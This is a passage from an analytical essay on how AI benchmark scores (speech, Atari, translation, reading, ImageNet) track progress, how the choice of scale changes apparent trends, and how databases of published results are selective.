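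In Eckersley and Nasser's data, the lowest error rate on Switchboard fell from 16.1% in August 2011 to 11.5% in 2013, 8.0% in 2015 and 5.5% in March 2017. This was a factor of about 2.9, compared with a factor of 11 for ImageNet over nearly the same years.

The series shows steady improvement, but it starts too late to show the most important step. The 16.1% comes from a Microsoft system that was among the first to apply deep networks to conversational speech. Constantin used older data and found that progress on conversations had been levelling off, with error rates well above 10%, until deep networks produced a sudden drop in 2011.

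Switchboard scores were also harder to compare than ImageNet scores because no rule limited which recordings teams could train on. Baidu's Deep Speech system had an error rate of 20% in 2014 when trained on Switchboard alone. Adding Fisher, a larger set of telephone calls, lowered it to 12.6%, a drop of 7.4 percentage points. By comparison, the record error rate fell by 10.6 points from 2011 to 2017. Several of the later record-holders also trained on Fisher.

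The 5.5% is also specific to one part of the test. A companion set of calls, CallHome, is harder, and the same IBM system had an error of 10.3% on it. Noise made a bigger difference. On CHiME, a benchmark with real background noise, Baidu's error fell from 67.9% in December 2014 to 21.8% a year later, when its error on clean recordings from the same benchmark was only 3.3%. Errors fell under all these conditions, but a graph of Switchboard alone would have given a poor idea of how well a program could transcribe speech in a noisy place.

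### Atari games

Atari scores, by contrast, measure how well a program acts. The program receives the screen image, chooses joystick moves, and learns by trial and error which moves lead to more points, a method called reinforcement learning. The London company DeepMind made the method famous in February 2015 with DQN, which used a convolutional network to process the screen image and estimate how many points each move would eventually bring.

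A point in one game is worth nothing in another, so researchers put games on a common scale by comparing the program with a professional games tester. Constantin gives the formula:

relative score = (program − random play) / (human − random play)

Random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%. If random play earns 100 points and the tester earns 1,100, a program with 600 points scores 50%.

The scale inflates scores in games where the tester barely beats random play. If random play earns 100 points and the tester 110, a program with 300 points scores 2,000%. A few games like this can dominate an average over fifty, so the average can rise sharply while the program still fails at many of them. This is one reason for caution about the shape of a graph that Constantin reproduces from Brundage's blog, in which Atari performance seems to grow exponentially. Years later, Clark made a similar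 point about face recognition. He told Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI, that anyone with a single performance score is "likely to get something wrong", because a system can be good overall and bad at recognising one group of people.

Eckersley and Nasser recorded raw points instead, game by game. The table gives five examples.

| Game | Best in 2012 | DQN, February 2015 | Best by August 2017 |
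|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 939 | 3,069 | 4,461 |
| Venture | 66 | 380 | 1,520 |
| Video Pinball | 19,761 | 42,684 | 949,604 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1,981 | 3,393 | 18,082 |
| Zaxxon | 3,365 | 4,977 | 24,622 |

The 2012 programs used simpler learning methods without deep networks. Constantin wrote that arcade games had no results from before deep learning to compare with. The 2012 scores partly provide that comparison, and DQN beat all five. But they come from a single month, so there is still no earlier trend to show whether DQN was a jump.

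The points on an Atari graph are also less comparable than they look. DQN scored 3,069 on Alien in DeepMind's original paper. In a later paper, the same method scored 1,620 when each game began with a random number of idle moves, and only 634 when it took over from positions that expert human players had reached. The later starting rules were meant to put programs in more varied situations, and the lower scores suggest that DQN depended heavily on how its games began. A line of record scores that mixes these rules could rise or fall severalfold without any change in the program.

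By August 2017 Eckersley and Nasser counted 46 Atari games as solved, out of 57 if the duplicate entry for *Pitfall!* is excluded. The unsolved games included Alien, Ms. Pac-Man and Montezuma's Revenge. The 46 solved games made up three-quarters of all the solved metrics in the collection, so a graph of "benchmarks solved by AI" drawn from this data would mostly have shown Atari results.

### Translation

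A sentence has no single correct translation, which makes translation programs hard to score automatically. The usual measure is BLEU, which counts how many words and short phrases in a program's output also appear in a professional translator's version.

1. For every length from one to four words, find the share of the output's word sequences that also occur in the human translation. Call these shares p₁ to p₄.
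2. Take their geometric mean, (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼.
3. If the output is shorter than the human version, multiply by exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the human version and c the length of the output. Otherwise a program could score well by translating only the easy words.

Suppose the human version is "the committee will vote on the new budget tomorrow", and one program produces "the committee will vote on the budget tomorrow". All 8 of the program's words match, along with 6 of 7 pairs, 4 of 6 triples and 3 of 5 sequences of four. The geometric mean of these shares is 0.77, and the penalty for being one word short lowers it to 0.68. A second program produces "tomorrow the panel votes on the new budget". Its matching shares are 6/8, 3/7, 2/6 and 1/5, for a score of 0.34. The first translation scores twice as high even though it drops the word "new" and the second keeps the whole meaning.

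Researchers compute BLEU over thousands of sentences, so that chance differences in wording partly cancel out, and usually multiply the score by 100. On a set of news articles from 2014, the record for English to French rose from 37.0 in February 2014 to 41.3 in May 2017. The record for English to German rose from 20.7 to 26.4.

Translation scores did not jump suddenly as speech scores did. The score of 37.0 came from an older method that assembled translations from a table of phrases. The first purely neural systems on the French test, in September 2014, scored 34.8 and 36.2. A neural system passed 37.0 by half a point that October.

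Constantin was not sure that BLEU showed any progress. She found that the best Arabic-to-English score in OpenMT, a translation contest, fell from 0.48 in 2008 to about 0.40 in 2012, while the best Chinese-to-English score rose from 0.30 to 0.32. This comparison is weak because the contest used different texts in different years. She also pointed out that people rated Google's 2016 neural translations 60–87% higher than its previous ones, even though the BLEU scores looked unremarkable. BLEU may not have captured much of the improvement.

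BLEU can also score a translation too high. Shakirov describes a Chinese-to-English system whose score rose from 33.2 to 40.1 after its designers trained it to maximise that score directly. A human translator scored 35.8 on the same test. Shakirov presents this as an impressive result, but BLEU measures how closely a translation matches the wording of professional translators, so the system did not necessarily translate better than the human. BLEU is therefore the least reliable of the series here, and it does not support a confident "yes" or "no" about translation.

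### Answering questions about a text

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) contains Wikipedia passages and questions about them. Each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Exact match is the share of questions for which the program picks exactly the words that a person chose. The F1 score gives partial credit. If the person chose "Denver Broncos" and the program picks "champions Denver Broncos", two of the program's three words are correct (⅔) and its answer includes both of the person's words (1). F1 is the harmonic mean of those two shares, 2 × (⅔ × 1) / (⅔ + 1) = 0.8.

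In Eckersley and Nasser's data, the record F1 score rose from 80.4 in November 2016 to 84.9 in August 2017, and exact match rose from 71.6 to 77.7. That is fast, but the series covers less than ten months. Every system in it is a neural network, so it can't show whether deep learning improved on older methods.

Scores on a new benchmark may also climb quickly at first because researchers are still adapting existing methods to it. For example, an older reading test asked programs to fill in a missing name in a summary of a CNN news story. The record on that test rose almost 12 points between June 2015 and March 2016, from 63.8% to 75.4%, and another 2.5 points over the next nine months.

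### Did scores rise everywhere?

The following table brings together some of the series in the EFF collection outside ImageNet and Atari.

| Task | Measure | Early record | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing phone calls (Switchboard) | Word error, % | 16.1 (2011) | 5.5 (2017) |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | % correct | 54.2 (2012) | 77.3 (2016) |
| Answering questions about photographs (VQA) | % correct | 58.2 (2015) | 66.5 (2016) |
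| Translating English to French | BLEU | 37.0 (2014) | 41.3 (2017) |
| Answering questions about a text (SQuAD) | F1 | 80.4 (2016) | 84.9 (2017) |
| Predicting the next character of English text (Hutter Prize) | Bits per character | 1.60 (2011) | 1.31 (2016) |
| Holding a conversation (Loebner Prize) | % of marks | 89.2 (2014) | 90.0 (2016) |

Almost every series improved, so in a loose sense Clark was right. But a record can only stay level or improve, and people collect scores for benchmarks on which researchers are still publishing. The exceptions tend to be benchmarks that researchers lost interest in or on which the new methods made little progress. On MSRC-21, where a program has to label every pixel of a photograph, the best result was 87.0% in 2010, and nobody in the EFF data had beaten it by 2014. Chatbots in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the Turing test, scored about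 as well in 2016 as in 2014, although the questions changed each year.

Improvement in many fields at once was not new either, since Grace had found it in most of her domains before deep learning had spread much beyond speech and vision. Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year for four decades on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Go programs had gained about one stone (a step in the handicap system) a year for three decades. The largest number factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades. Progress was mostly smooth from year to year. For machine learning, though, Grace reported "steeply diminishing" gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress in some vision tasks.

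The unusual development after 2011 was the break from the old trend, and Constantin found it in only some fields. Image recognition and conversational speech jumped. Translation and arcade games were unclear, for the reasons given above. In written language she found no sign that deep learning had beaten the old trend on any task with a long enough record:

- On analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, scores had risen roughly in a straight line to the level of an average applicant, and none of the programs used deep learning.
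- In choosing the sentence that answers a question, neural networks arrived in 2014 and did little better than the best programs of 2013.
- In recognising that two passages mean the same thing, the best program still used an older technique, matrix factorisation.

In the EFF data, five speech benchmarks counted as solved in August 2017, but only one benchmark for written language did. That was bAbI, a set of simple reasoning questions, and it counted as solved only in the version with 10,000 training examples for each kind of question.

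Strategy games are harder to classify. *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016) quotes the president of the British Go Association, who called the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the professional player Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". According to Constantin, Brundage argued that the victory was not very surprising given how much hardware, data and effort DeepMind had used. Constantin agreed and put Go with the fields that had stayed on trend. In chess, the best deep-learning program she knew of was rated 2,412, about the level of ordinary chess programs in the late 1990s.

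By early 2017, the evidence that progress had sped up came mainly from two fields, both of which involve recognising patterns in sights or sounds. Constantin guessed that deep learning might suit the senses better than language and symbols. That was a reasonable reading of her graphs, but large neural language models proved it wrong within a few years. Her flat curves showed past progress accurately but were a poor guide to which field would improve sharply next.

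### Shared methods and shared hardware

The jumps in vision and speech had a common cause, and the EFF tables show methods moving directly from vision to speech. A program can turn a recording into a kind of picture, with time along one side and pitch along the other, which a network designed for photographs can then process. According to the notes beside the speech records, IBM's 6.6% in June 2016 used a VGG network, Microsoft's 6.3% that September combined VGG with ResNet, and IBM's 5.5% in March 2017 used ResNet again. Both designs had first succeeded in the ImageNet contest, between six months and three years earlier.

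Researchers also used convolutional networks outside image classification. DQN used one to process Atari screens. The best French and German translation scores of May 2017 came from a convolutional network that moved its filters along a sentence instead of across an image. In Benenson's tables, the best result for finding objects in the 2010 PASCAL VOC photographs rose from 40.4% in 2013 to 53.7% in 2014, when the top score came from a convolutional network first trained on ImageNet.

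The fields also shared hardware. On *Odd Lots*, Clark complained that he had never managed to get Bloomberg to run a story about Nvidia, whose graphics processors were in "every single AI research paper". In a speech the year before, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) attributed the 2012 ImageNet result to more data and more computing power. Grace attributed roughly half of the progress in chess and Go to faster computers, which suggests that common hardware was already improving results in separate fields before deep learning. But the algorithms in the domains she studied were mostly unrelated. A better way to search chess positions, for example, did not help anyone factor large numbers. After 2011, the fields began to share algorithms too.

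This affects how much the graphs prove when someone puts them side by side. Statisticians have a simple formula for the number of independent observations that a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the average correlation between them. Four unrelated curves count as four observations, but if the correlation is 0.8, they count as 4 / 3.4, or about 1.2. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the correlation between curves that depend on the same chips and network designs must be closer to 0.8 than to zero. Clark's graphs of vision, sound and games therefore gave little more evidence that progress would continue than one good graph would have. If graphics processors had stopped improving, or convolutional networks had reached their limit, all the curves could have flattened together.

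The same overlap makes the graphs better evidence for Clark's other conclusion, that the technology was general-purpose. A method that works on photographs might well fail on speech, so each new field was a separate test with its own data. Deep learning passed several of these tests in about five years. The results in written language mattered a lot for this claim because that was the main field where researchers had tried deep learning and seen little benefit.

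The same method could be used to build programs for many tasks, but each program was limited to its own task. Brundage, whom Constantin quotes, described the progress up to then as "general approaches for building narrow systems". The network that transcribed phone calls could not play Alien, and DeepMind trained a new copy of DQN for each game. Eckersley and Nasser included a metric for whether a single system could solve every other solved problem in their collection, but it had no measurements.

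## How the choice of scale changes the trend

The same ImageNet scores can look like slowing, steady or accelerating progress, depending on the vertical axis. In January 2017, Sarah Constantin's survey *Performance Trends in AI* plotted the best accuracy in each contest and found a sharp rise in 2012 "followed by a leveling-off". She thought image recognition might be close to solved, or close to the limits of deep learning. Others pointed out that accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink near the top however quickly programs improve. Constantin added a correction, and in February she replotted the scores as the negative logarithm of the error rate. On that scale, the best scores rose in a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, with a jump in 2012.

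### The contest record on four scales

The table gives each winning score in four forms. Accuracy is 100% minus the top-5 error. The log error column shows −log₂(error), which rises by one each time the error halves. An error of 25% gives 2, and 12.5% gives 3. The reciprocal, 1/error, is the average number of photographs per miss.

| Year | Accuracy (%) | Error (%) | Log error, −log₂(error) | Photographs per miss, 1/error |
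|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 71.8 | 28.2 | 1.83 | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 74.2 | 25.8 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 83.6 | 16.4 | 2.61 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 88.3 | 11.7 | 3.10 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 3.90 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 96.4 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 28.0 |
| 2016 | 97.0 | 2.99 | 5.06 | 33.4 |
| 2017 | 97.8 | 2.25 | 5.47 | 44.4 |

Accuracy rose by 6.4 points a year from 2011 to 2014 but by only 1.5 points a year from 2014 to 2017. The error rate is 100% minus accuracy, so its decline slowed just as much. On a log scale, progress was close to steady, with the error rate halving 0.65 times a year in the earlier period and 0.52 times a year in the later one. The number of photographs per error grew by 3.7 a year in the earlier period and 9.8 a year in the later one, so progress sped up on that scale.

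The scale also affects which year looks most important. The largest gain in accuracy, 9.4 points, came with AlexNet in 2012. But ResNet cut the record error by a larger share in 2015, 47% compared with AlexNet's 36%.

The choice of scale can also reverse comparisons between tasks. Russakovsky and colleagues measure progress differently for classification and detection, reporting a 4.2-fold fall in classification error between 2010 and 2014 and a 1.9-fold rise in the detection score between 2013 and 2014. From 2013 to 2014, the detection score rose by 94% and classification accuracy by 6%, which makes progress in detection look much faster. But the distance left to 100% shrank more in classification (43%) than in detection (28%).

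### Halving times and wrong labels

A halving time sums up a trend on the log scale:

halving time = years / log₂(starting error / final error)

From 2010 to 2017 the error fell from 28.2% to 2.25%, a factor of 12.5. That is 3.65 halvings in seven years, or one every 1.9 years on average.

The pace varied a lot around this average. The error halved every 1.4 years from 2011 to 2015 but every 3.0 years from 2015 to 2017. Constantin's plot stopped in 2016, so it included only one of the two slow years. Luck in the choice of test photographs could only move the later figure to between about 2.7 and 3.4 years, which is too little to explain the difference.

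Wrong labels might explain this. If some photographs are mislabeled in ways that even an accurate program would not match, the error cannot fall to zero, and the part that programs can still remove is smaller than the total error. The following results come from subtracting an assumed error floor from every score before calculating the halving times.

| Assumed floor (percentage points) | Halving time, 2011–2015 (years) | Halving time, 2015–2017 (years) |
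|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

With a floor of 1.5 points, most of the slowdown disappears, and with 2.0 points progress speeds up, but both figures are only illustrations. The floor of 0.3 points comes from the organisers' hand check of the test labels, and with it the later halving time is still twice the earlier one.

That check found only five wrong labels, and it was large enough to make a mislabelling rate above about 0.8% unlikely. An error floor of 1.5 points would therefore also require many ambiguous photographs, but allowing five guesses already prevents many of the errors these would cause. A program can also learn the labellers' habits and match a label that a careful person would reject. So the slowdown after 2015 was probably real, though smaller than the raw figures suggest.

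A curve can still flatten on a log scale. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, Constantin put the best error at 0.7–0.8% in 1998, about 0.4% five years later and 0.23% by about 2013. The halving time rose from five or six years to more than twelve. When she replotted six image benchmarks by log error, MNIST was the one possible exception to the upward trend. Its test set has 10,000 digits, so an error of 0.23% is 23 digits, and a handful of illegible ones would be enough to flatten the curve.

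### How many years ahead was AlexNet?

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates how many years of progress at the previous rate AlexNet's 2012 improvement was equal to. The estimate is 3 years using raw error, 4 using log error and 6 using the reciprocal of error. The research group was looking for inventions that had jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend.

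Readers can reproduce these figures from the winning scores of 2010, 2011 and 2012. The change from 2010 to 2011 is the earlier yearly rate of progress. Dividing the change from 2011 to 2012 by that rate gives the number of years' worth of progress made in 2012. The last column is that number minus one, because one year of progress was expected anyway.

| Scale | Change, 2010–2011 | Change, 2011–2012 | Years of progress | Years ahead of trend |
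|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (percentage points) | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Log error (halvings) | 0.128 | 0.654 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per miss | 0.330 | 2.222 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts considered the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate more plausible scales than the error rate itself, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. Both changes are one percentage point, but the second removes half of the remaining errors.

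The shortage of earlier data is a bigger weakness than the choice of scale. Two contests give only one interval, and a curve of any shape can pass through two points, so AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous". The estimates also depend heavily on the 2011 score. If XRCE's winning error had been 26.8% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet would have been about 6, 9 or 12 years ahead, depending on the scale, and the last figure passes the ten-year mark. With a winning error of 24.8%, the estimates would be about 1.5, 2 and 3 years. If XRCE had not entered, the best error in 2011 would have been 31.0%, worse than the 2010 record, so the earlier rate of progress would have been zero and the jump infinite.

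The 2011 score could plausibly have shifted by a point, since about a third of the classes changed that year. The estimates show little more than that AlexNet was well ahead of a very short trend.

On a log plot, 2012 looks more like the start of a steeper slope than a one-off jump. After a one-off jump, the record error would have gone back to falling by about 9% a year, as it had before 2012. Instead it fell by 29% in 2013, 43% in 2014 and 47% in 2015.

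### What "exponential" means for an error rate

When people call the ImageNet trend exponential, the defensible meaning is that the error shrank by a roughly constant factor each year:

error after t years = starting error × (1/2)^(t/h)

Here h is the halving time. With h = 1.9 years, the error falls by about 30% a year. If the error follows this formula exactly, accuracy levels off as it approaches 100%, the log of the error falls in a straight line, and the number of photographs per miss grows by about 44% a year. Only photographs per miss grows exponentially, and nothing in the data makes it the true measure of ability. The falling error therefore doesn't show that the ability to recognise images grows exponentially.

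The trend in chess also depends on the scale. Constantin notes that linear growth in Elo ratings is equivalent to exponential growth in the underlying strengths. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Chess programs gained 50 points a year for decades, which multiplied their odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(50/400), or about 1.33, each year. A program that started level with that opponent would be expected to score 91% after eight years, counting a draw as half a win, and 99% after sixteen. Its score would level off while its rating rose linearly and its odds grew exponentially.

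Which of these matters depends on what people use the program for. If a task requires the program to label several photographs correctly in a row, and its errors are independent, the chance of success is its accuracy raised to the power of the number of photographs.

| Photographs in a row | 2010 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 | 4% | 50% | 80% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 10% |

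For single photographs, most of the progress came before 2014. For runs of a hundred, nearly all of it came afterwards.

### The argument that ability has no natural scale

Two essays from 2026 apply this problem to AI progress in general. Lizka Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, published in February, compared benchmark scores to a funhouse mirror that stretches some parts of a system's ability and squashes others. Lewis's *General capability* developed the argument in August.

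According to Lewis, saying that one model was a bigger advance than another, or that progress is accelerating, requires an interval scale, on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 1 °C to 2 °C is the same increase in temperature as going from 2 °C to 3 °C. Saying that ability doubled, or grew exponentially, requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Two kelvins is twice as hot as one, but this isn't true of degrees Celsius because 0 °C is not a true zero.

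Benchmark scores form a ratio scale, since 20% is twice 10%, but doubling a score doesn't necessarily mean doubling the underlying ability. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. According to Lewis, benchmarks mostly support claims about how systems rank. How much better one system is than another depends on an unknown conversion from score to ability, which may differ from one part of the scale to the next. For an autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may matter, while for a system that makes scientific discoveries, any success rate above zero could be transformative.

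The choice of test items also distorts the scale. Vaintrob gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, where a gain of 20 percentage points could mean that a model had become much better at mathematics or that it had learned one skill that solved 60 similar problems. ImageNet's 120 dog breeds form a similar cluster. A program that had misclassified every dog and learned to classify them all correctly would gain 12 points, which is more than AlexNet's lead over the runner-up.

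One option is to treat each question as an opponent and convert scores into something like Elo ratings. On that scale, ImageNet winners gained about 490 points from 2010 to 2017, or 70 a year, compared with 50 a year for chess programs. This doesn't show that vision improved faster than chess, because doing well on 100,000 particular photographs is not the same as being good at seeing. Elo works for chess, as Lewis explains, because being good at chess is nearly the same as beating other players.

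Newer measures that combine many benchmarks face the same objection. The research group Epoch AI describes its capability index as linear, so a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the spacing comes from the curve the designers assume between ability and score. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also tests a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and according to Lewis the two fit the benchmark data about equally well. But they produce quite different trends for ImageNet. Compared with the previous three years, progress after 2014 slowed by about three-quarters with the straight line and about a quarter with the S-shaped curve.

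### Choosing a scale by what it predicts

Some readers of the essays thought this standard was too strict. A commenter on Lewis's essay pointed out that even the kelvin scale is not obviously the right one. Cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature, so for some purposes the step from 10 to 100 kelvins might count as equal to the step from 100 to 1,000. The commenter argued that scientists and engineers decide which outcome they care about, look for measurements that predict it, and keep checking whether the prediction works. A commenter on Vaintrob's post asked when the rule that "straight lines remain straight" predicts well, even if someone chose the scale to make the line straight.

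The ImageNet scores provide a small test of this idea. The contest data stayed the same from 2012 on, so the next table extends a straight line through the 2012 and 2014 scores on each scale and converts the results back into error rates.

| Year | Actual error (%) | Line in raw error | Line in log error | Line in reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.57 | 1.85 | 4.28 | 5.17 |
| 2016 | 2.99 | below zero | 2.74 | 4.21 |
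| 2017 | 2.25 | below zero | 1.75 | 3.55 |

Log error gives the best forecast in all three years, and raw error soon gives impossible ones. This is a good reason to prefer Constantin's February plot for extending the trend. The case for the logarithm over the reciprocal is weaker, because the result depends on which years the line is drawn through. With a line through 2013 and 2014 instead, log error still does better for 2015, but the reciprocal does better for 2016 and 2017.

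A scale that predicts future ImageNet scores is justified only for that purpose. Lewis accepts that people can extend a trend in its own units, but points out that they still have to say what it would mean for a program to reach a given score. He and Vaintrob therefore prefer quantities that matter in themselves, such as money, even though these are harder to measure and often lag behind.

Some uses of image recognition have an obvious quantity to measure. An app might suggest five names for each photograph and leave the user to type one when all five are wrong. At the contest's error rates, the user would have typed 282 names per thousand photographs in 2010, 67 in 2014 and about 23 in 2017. Improvements over the first four years saved the user 215 names per thousand photographs, and improvements over the next three saved about 44. If each name takes the same time to type, the benefits to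 that user did level off, and Constantin's original plot of accuracy is the right one.

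## Databases of published results, selection and saturation

From 2018, a free website called Papers With Code took over much of the score collecting that Clark, EFF and others had done by hand. It linked papers to their software and ranked the reported results on each benchmark, so anyone could plot hundreds of benchmarks at once. But it still relied on the scores researchers chose to publish, which affects the shape of the curves.

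### Papers With Code

Contributors entered results in a separate table for each benchmark. Coursera's *Papers With Code* reports more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards (ranked tables of results) and 1,000 tasks on the site, which is probably an early count. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language alone, using a copy of the data from July 2022.

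Even so, Papers With Code was missing many results. Ott and colleagues picked 20 benchmark datasets at random and counted 7,595 papers that introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these papers and found that 14 reported a new record. At that rate, about 291 of the 7,595 papers would contain a record, but Papers With Code had records from only 95, or about a third. Since the estimate depends on just 14 papers, the true share could be from a fifth to just over half. A missing record makes the line on a plot rise too late or not far enough.

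Meta, which owned Papers with Code, closed the site in July 2025. The old data are still public, but according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code*, nobody maintains the record tables. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, added a feed of popular papers with links to their code. CodeSOTA publishes its own new tables. Niels, who works on Hugging Face's open-source team, has been rebuilding the old site, using AI agents to read the papers and checking the results himself. By mid-2026 he had included only prominent papers that he already knew held records, so his version is even more selective than the original.

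### ImageNet after the contest

After 2017 the AI Index had to continue its ImageNet series with validation scores from papers, usually given as top-1 accuracy. A trend line from 2010 to the present therefore combines results from two sets of photographs, and the labels for the second set are public.

The best published top-1 accuracy appears to be 91.1%, reported in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) for a network called BASIC-L. The team used an automated search to find a new rule for adjusting a network's weights, named it Lion, and retrained BASIC-L with it.

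| Year | Network | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Outside training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | CaiT-M48 | 86.5 | None |
| 2021 | CoAtNet-7 | 90.88 | JFT-3B |
| 2022 | CoCa | 91.0 | JFT-3B and ALIGN |
| 2023 | BASIC-L with Lion | 91.1 | Images and captions |

The leading networks first train on a huge outside collection and then adjust their weights on ImageNet's own training images. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* showed in July 2017 that this raised accuracy, using a Google collection called JFT-300M. Its successor JFT-3B, which *CoAtNet* (2021) used, has about three billion images, more than 2,000 times as many as ImageNet's training set. *CoCa* (2022) added ALIGN, a collection of web pictures with their captions, and its training took about five days on 2,048 of Google's chips, compared with about a week on two graphics processors for AlexNet.

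In the contest years, outside data improved the score by at most about a percentage point. By 2021 the difference was much larger. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (2021) reports 86.5% as the best result without outside data, while CoAtNet-7, which used outside data, reached 90.88% the same year. CoAtNet-7 made about a third fewer errors, though the two networks also differ in design.

Since then the record has barely moved. The gain from CoAtNet-7 to the 2023 score is 0.22 points, or 110 photographs out of 50,000.

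Nobody seems to keep a complete record any more. CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* listed only 22 results in May 2026, with CoCa first at 91.0%, so it omitted the 91.1% result. The tracker Wizwand splits ImageNet into several entries, with records of 90.88%, 90.94% and 88.4%. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still includes ImageNet as one of eleven lines in a chart of AI scores relative to human performance.

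Researchers still use ImageNet to choose between training methods. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) chose Lion partly because it raised zero-shot accuracy by 0.3%. In a zero-shot test, the program matches each photograph to a class name without having trained on ImageNet's labels.

### A thousand curves sorted by shape

Ott and colleagues used the Papers With Code data to study the typical shape of a record line. Their data covered 3,765 benchmarks across 947 tasks. They kept only record lines with at least five points over at least a year. This left 1,079 lines from 654 benchmarks, some of which had several metrics. They sorted the lines by shape with a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar examples.

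| Shape of the record line | Lines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then little or no improvement | 378 | 35% |
| Little improvement, then a sharp rise | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth. The 35% is easy to misread as the share of benchmarks that AI had solved. They give three possible reasons for a line going flat, and only the last is saturation: methods stop improving, researchers lose interest, or scores reach the benchmark's ceiling. They compared each line with its own highest score because nobody had measured the ceiling for most benchmarks. As a result, a line that stops after going from 40% to 42% can look the same as one that stops after going from 40% to 98%.

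A plateau does not necessarily mean that progress has ended. Of the 619 lines with a long flat stretch, 39% later rose steeply, and some of the others may have done so after the data ended.

### Benchmarks rescaled to human level

A plot by Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, became a common way to show that AI was improving faster. It puts ImageNet and other popular benchmarks on one scale, with the starting score at −1 and human performance at 0:

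rescaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

The normalised score is (X − H) / |S − H|, where X is the program's score, H is the human score, and S is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For example, S could be the 2010 contest winner's accuracy of 71.8%, and H the organisers' estimate of 94.9% for a trained person. AlexNet's 83.6% then becomes (83.6 − 94.9) / 23.1 = −0.49, about halfway from the starting score to human level. ResNet's 96.4% becomes +0.07, slightly above human level.

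The plot works well for comparing how long programs took to match the human score. This used to take decades, but it took only a few years on newer benchmarks and about one year on GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018. The plot works less well for comparing the size of the gains. One unit is 23.1 percentage points on ImageNet but would be only 2 points on a benchmark that started 2 points below human level. The lines also have to flatten soon after crossing zero. In the ImageNet example, a perfect program would score only +0.22.

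Kiela and colleagues drew the plot to argue for benchmarks that change as programs improve, with people writing new questions to fool the best current programs. They did not think that a program had human ability once it passed zero, the human score on the plot. Programs that scored above 90% on two standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored below 50% on the later rounds of questions written to fool programs.

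In 2023 Kiela and three colleagues published an update, *Plotting Progress in AI*, on the website of the company Contextual AI. They called the old plot "hopelessly outdated" and added harder language benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The new lines were slightly less steep, partly because researchers had begun testing language models with few or no training examples from the benchmark, which is harder. Even so, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, was the only benchmark on which models still scored well below humans.

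Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes these scores on a scale from −100 to 0, and its data also end in 2023. Kiela's team found many of the scores through Papers With Code, which Ott and colleagues also used. Plots that look independent can therefore be missing the same results.

### Which scores get published

Researchers have little reason to write a paper about a method that does worse than the old one. The absence of these failures hardly changes a plot of record scores, since they would fall below the record anyway. But it hides how many attempts each record took and makes the average published score higher than the average across all attempts.

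Many benchmarks also have too few results to show a trend. About half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates, and only 17% had a record line long enough for Ott and colleagues to classify. Among vision datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 21% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. The popular ones more often had their own leaderboard and authors from well-known institutions. It is unclear whether this selection makes progress look faster or slower, because researchers abandon benchmarks they cannot improve on as well as ones they have solved.

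Uneven tuning is another source of bias, because authors usually know their own method best and have more to gain from tuning it carefully than from tuning the older method they compare it with. Chen and colleagues guarded against this in their search for the optimizer Lion by giving the comparison methods four times as much computing power. On BASIC-L, Lion then beat an older optimizer by 2.6 points in zero-shot accuracy. The *Xray-Visual Models* team, which had not invented Lion, found a gain of only 0.3% over a different older optimizer. The two comparisons used different networks and rival optimizers, so they don't prove that anyone tuned unfairly, but they show why an inventor's own comparison is weak evidence of how much a method adds. Uneven tuning mostly affects which idea gets the credit for a gain, since a record is still a score that some program reached.

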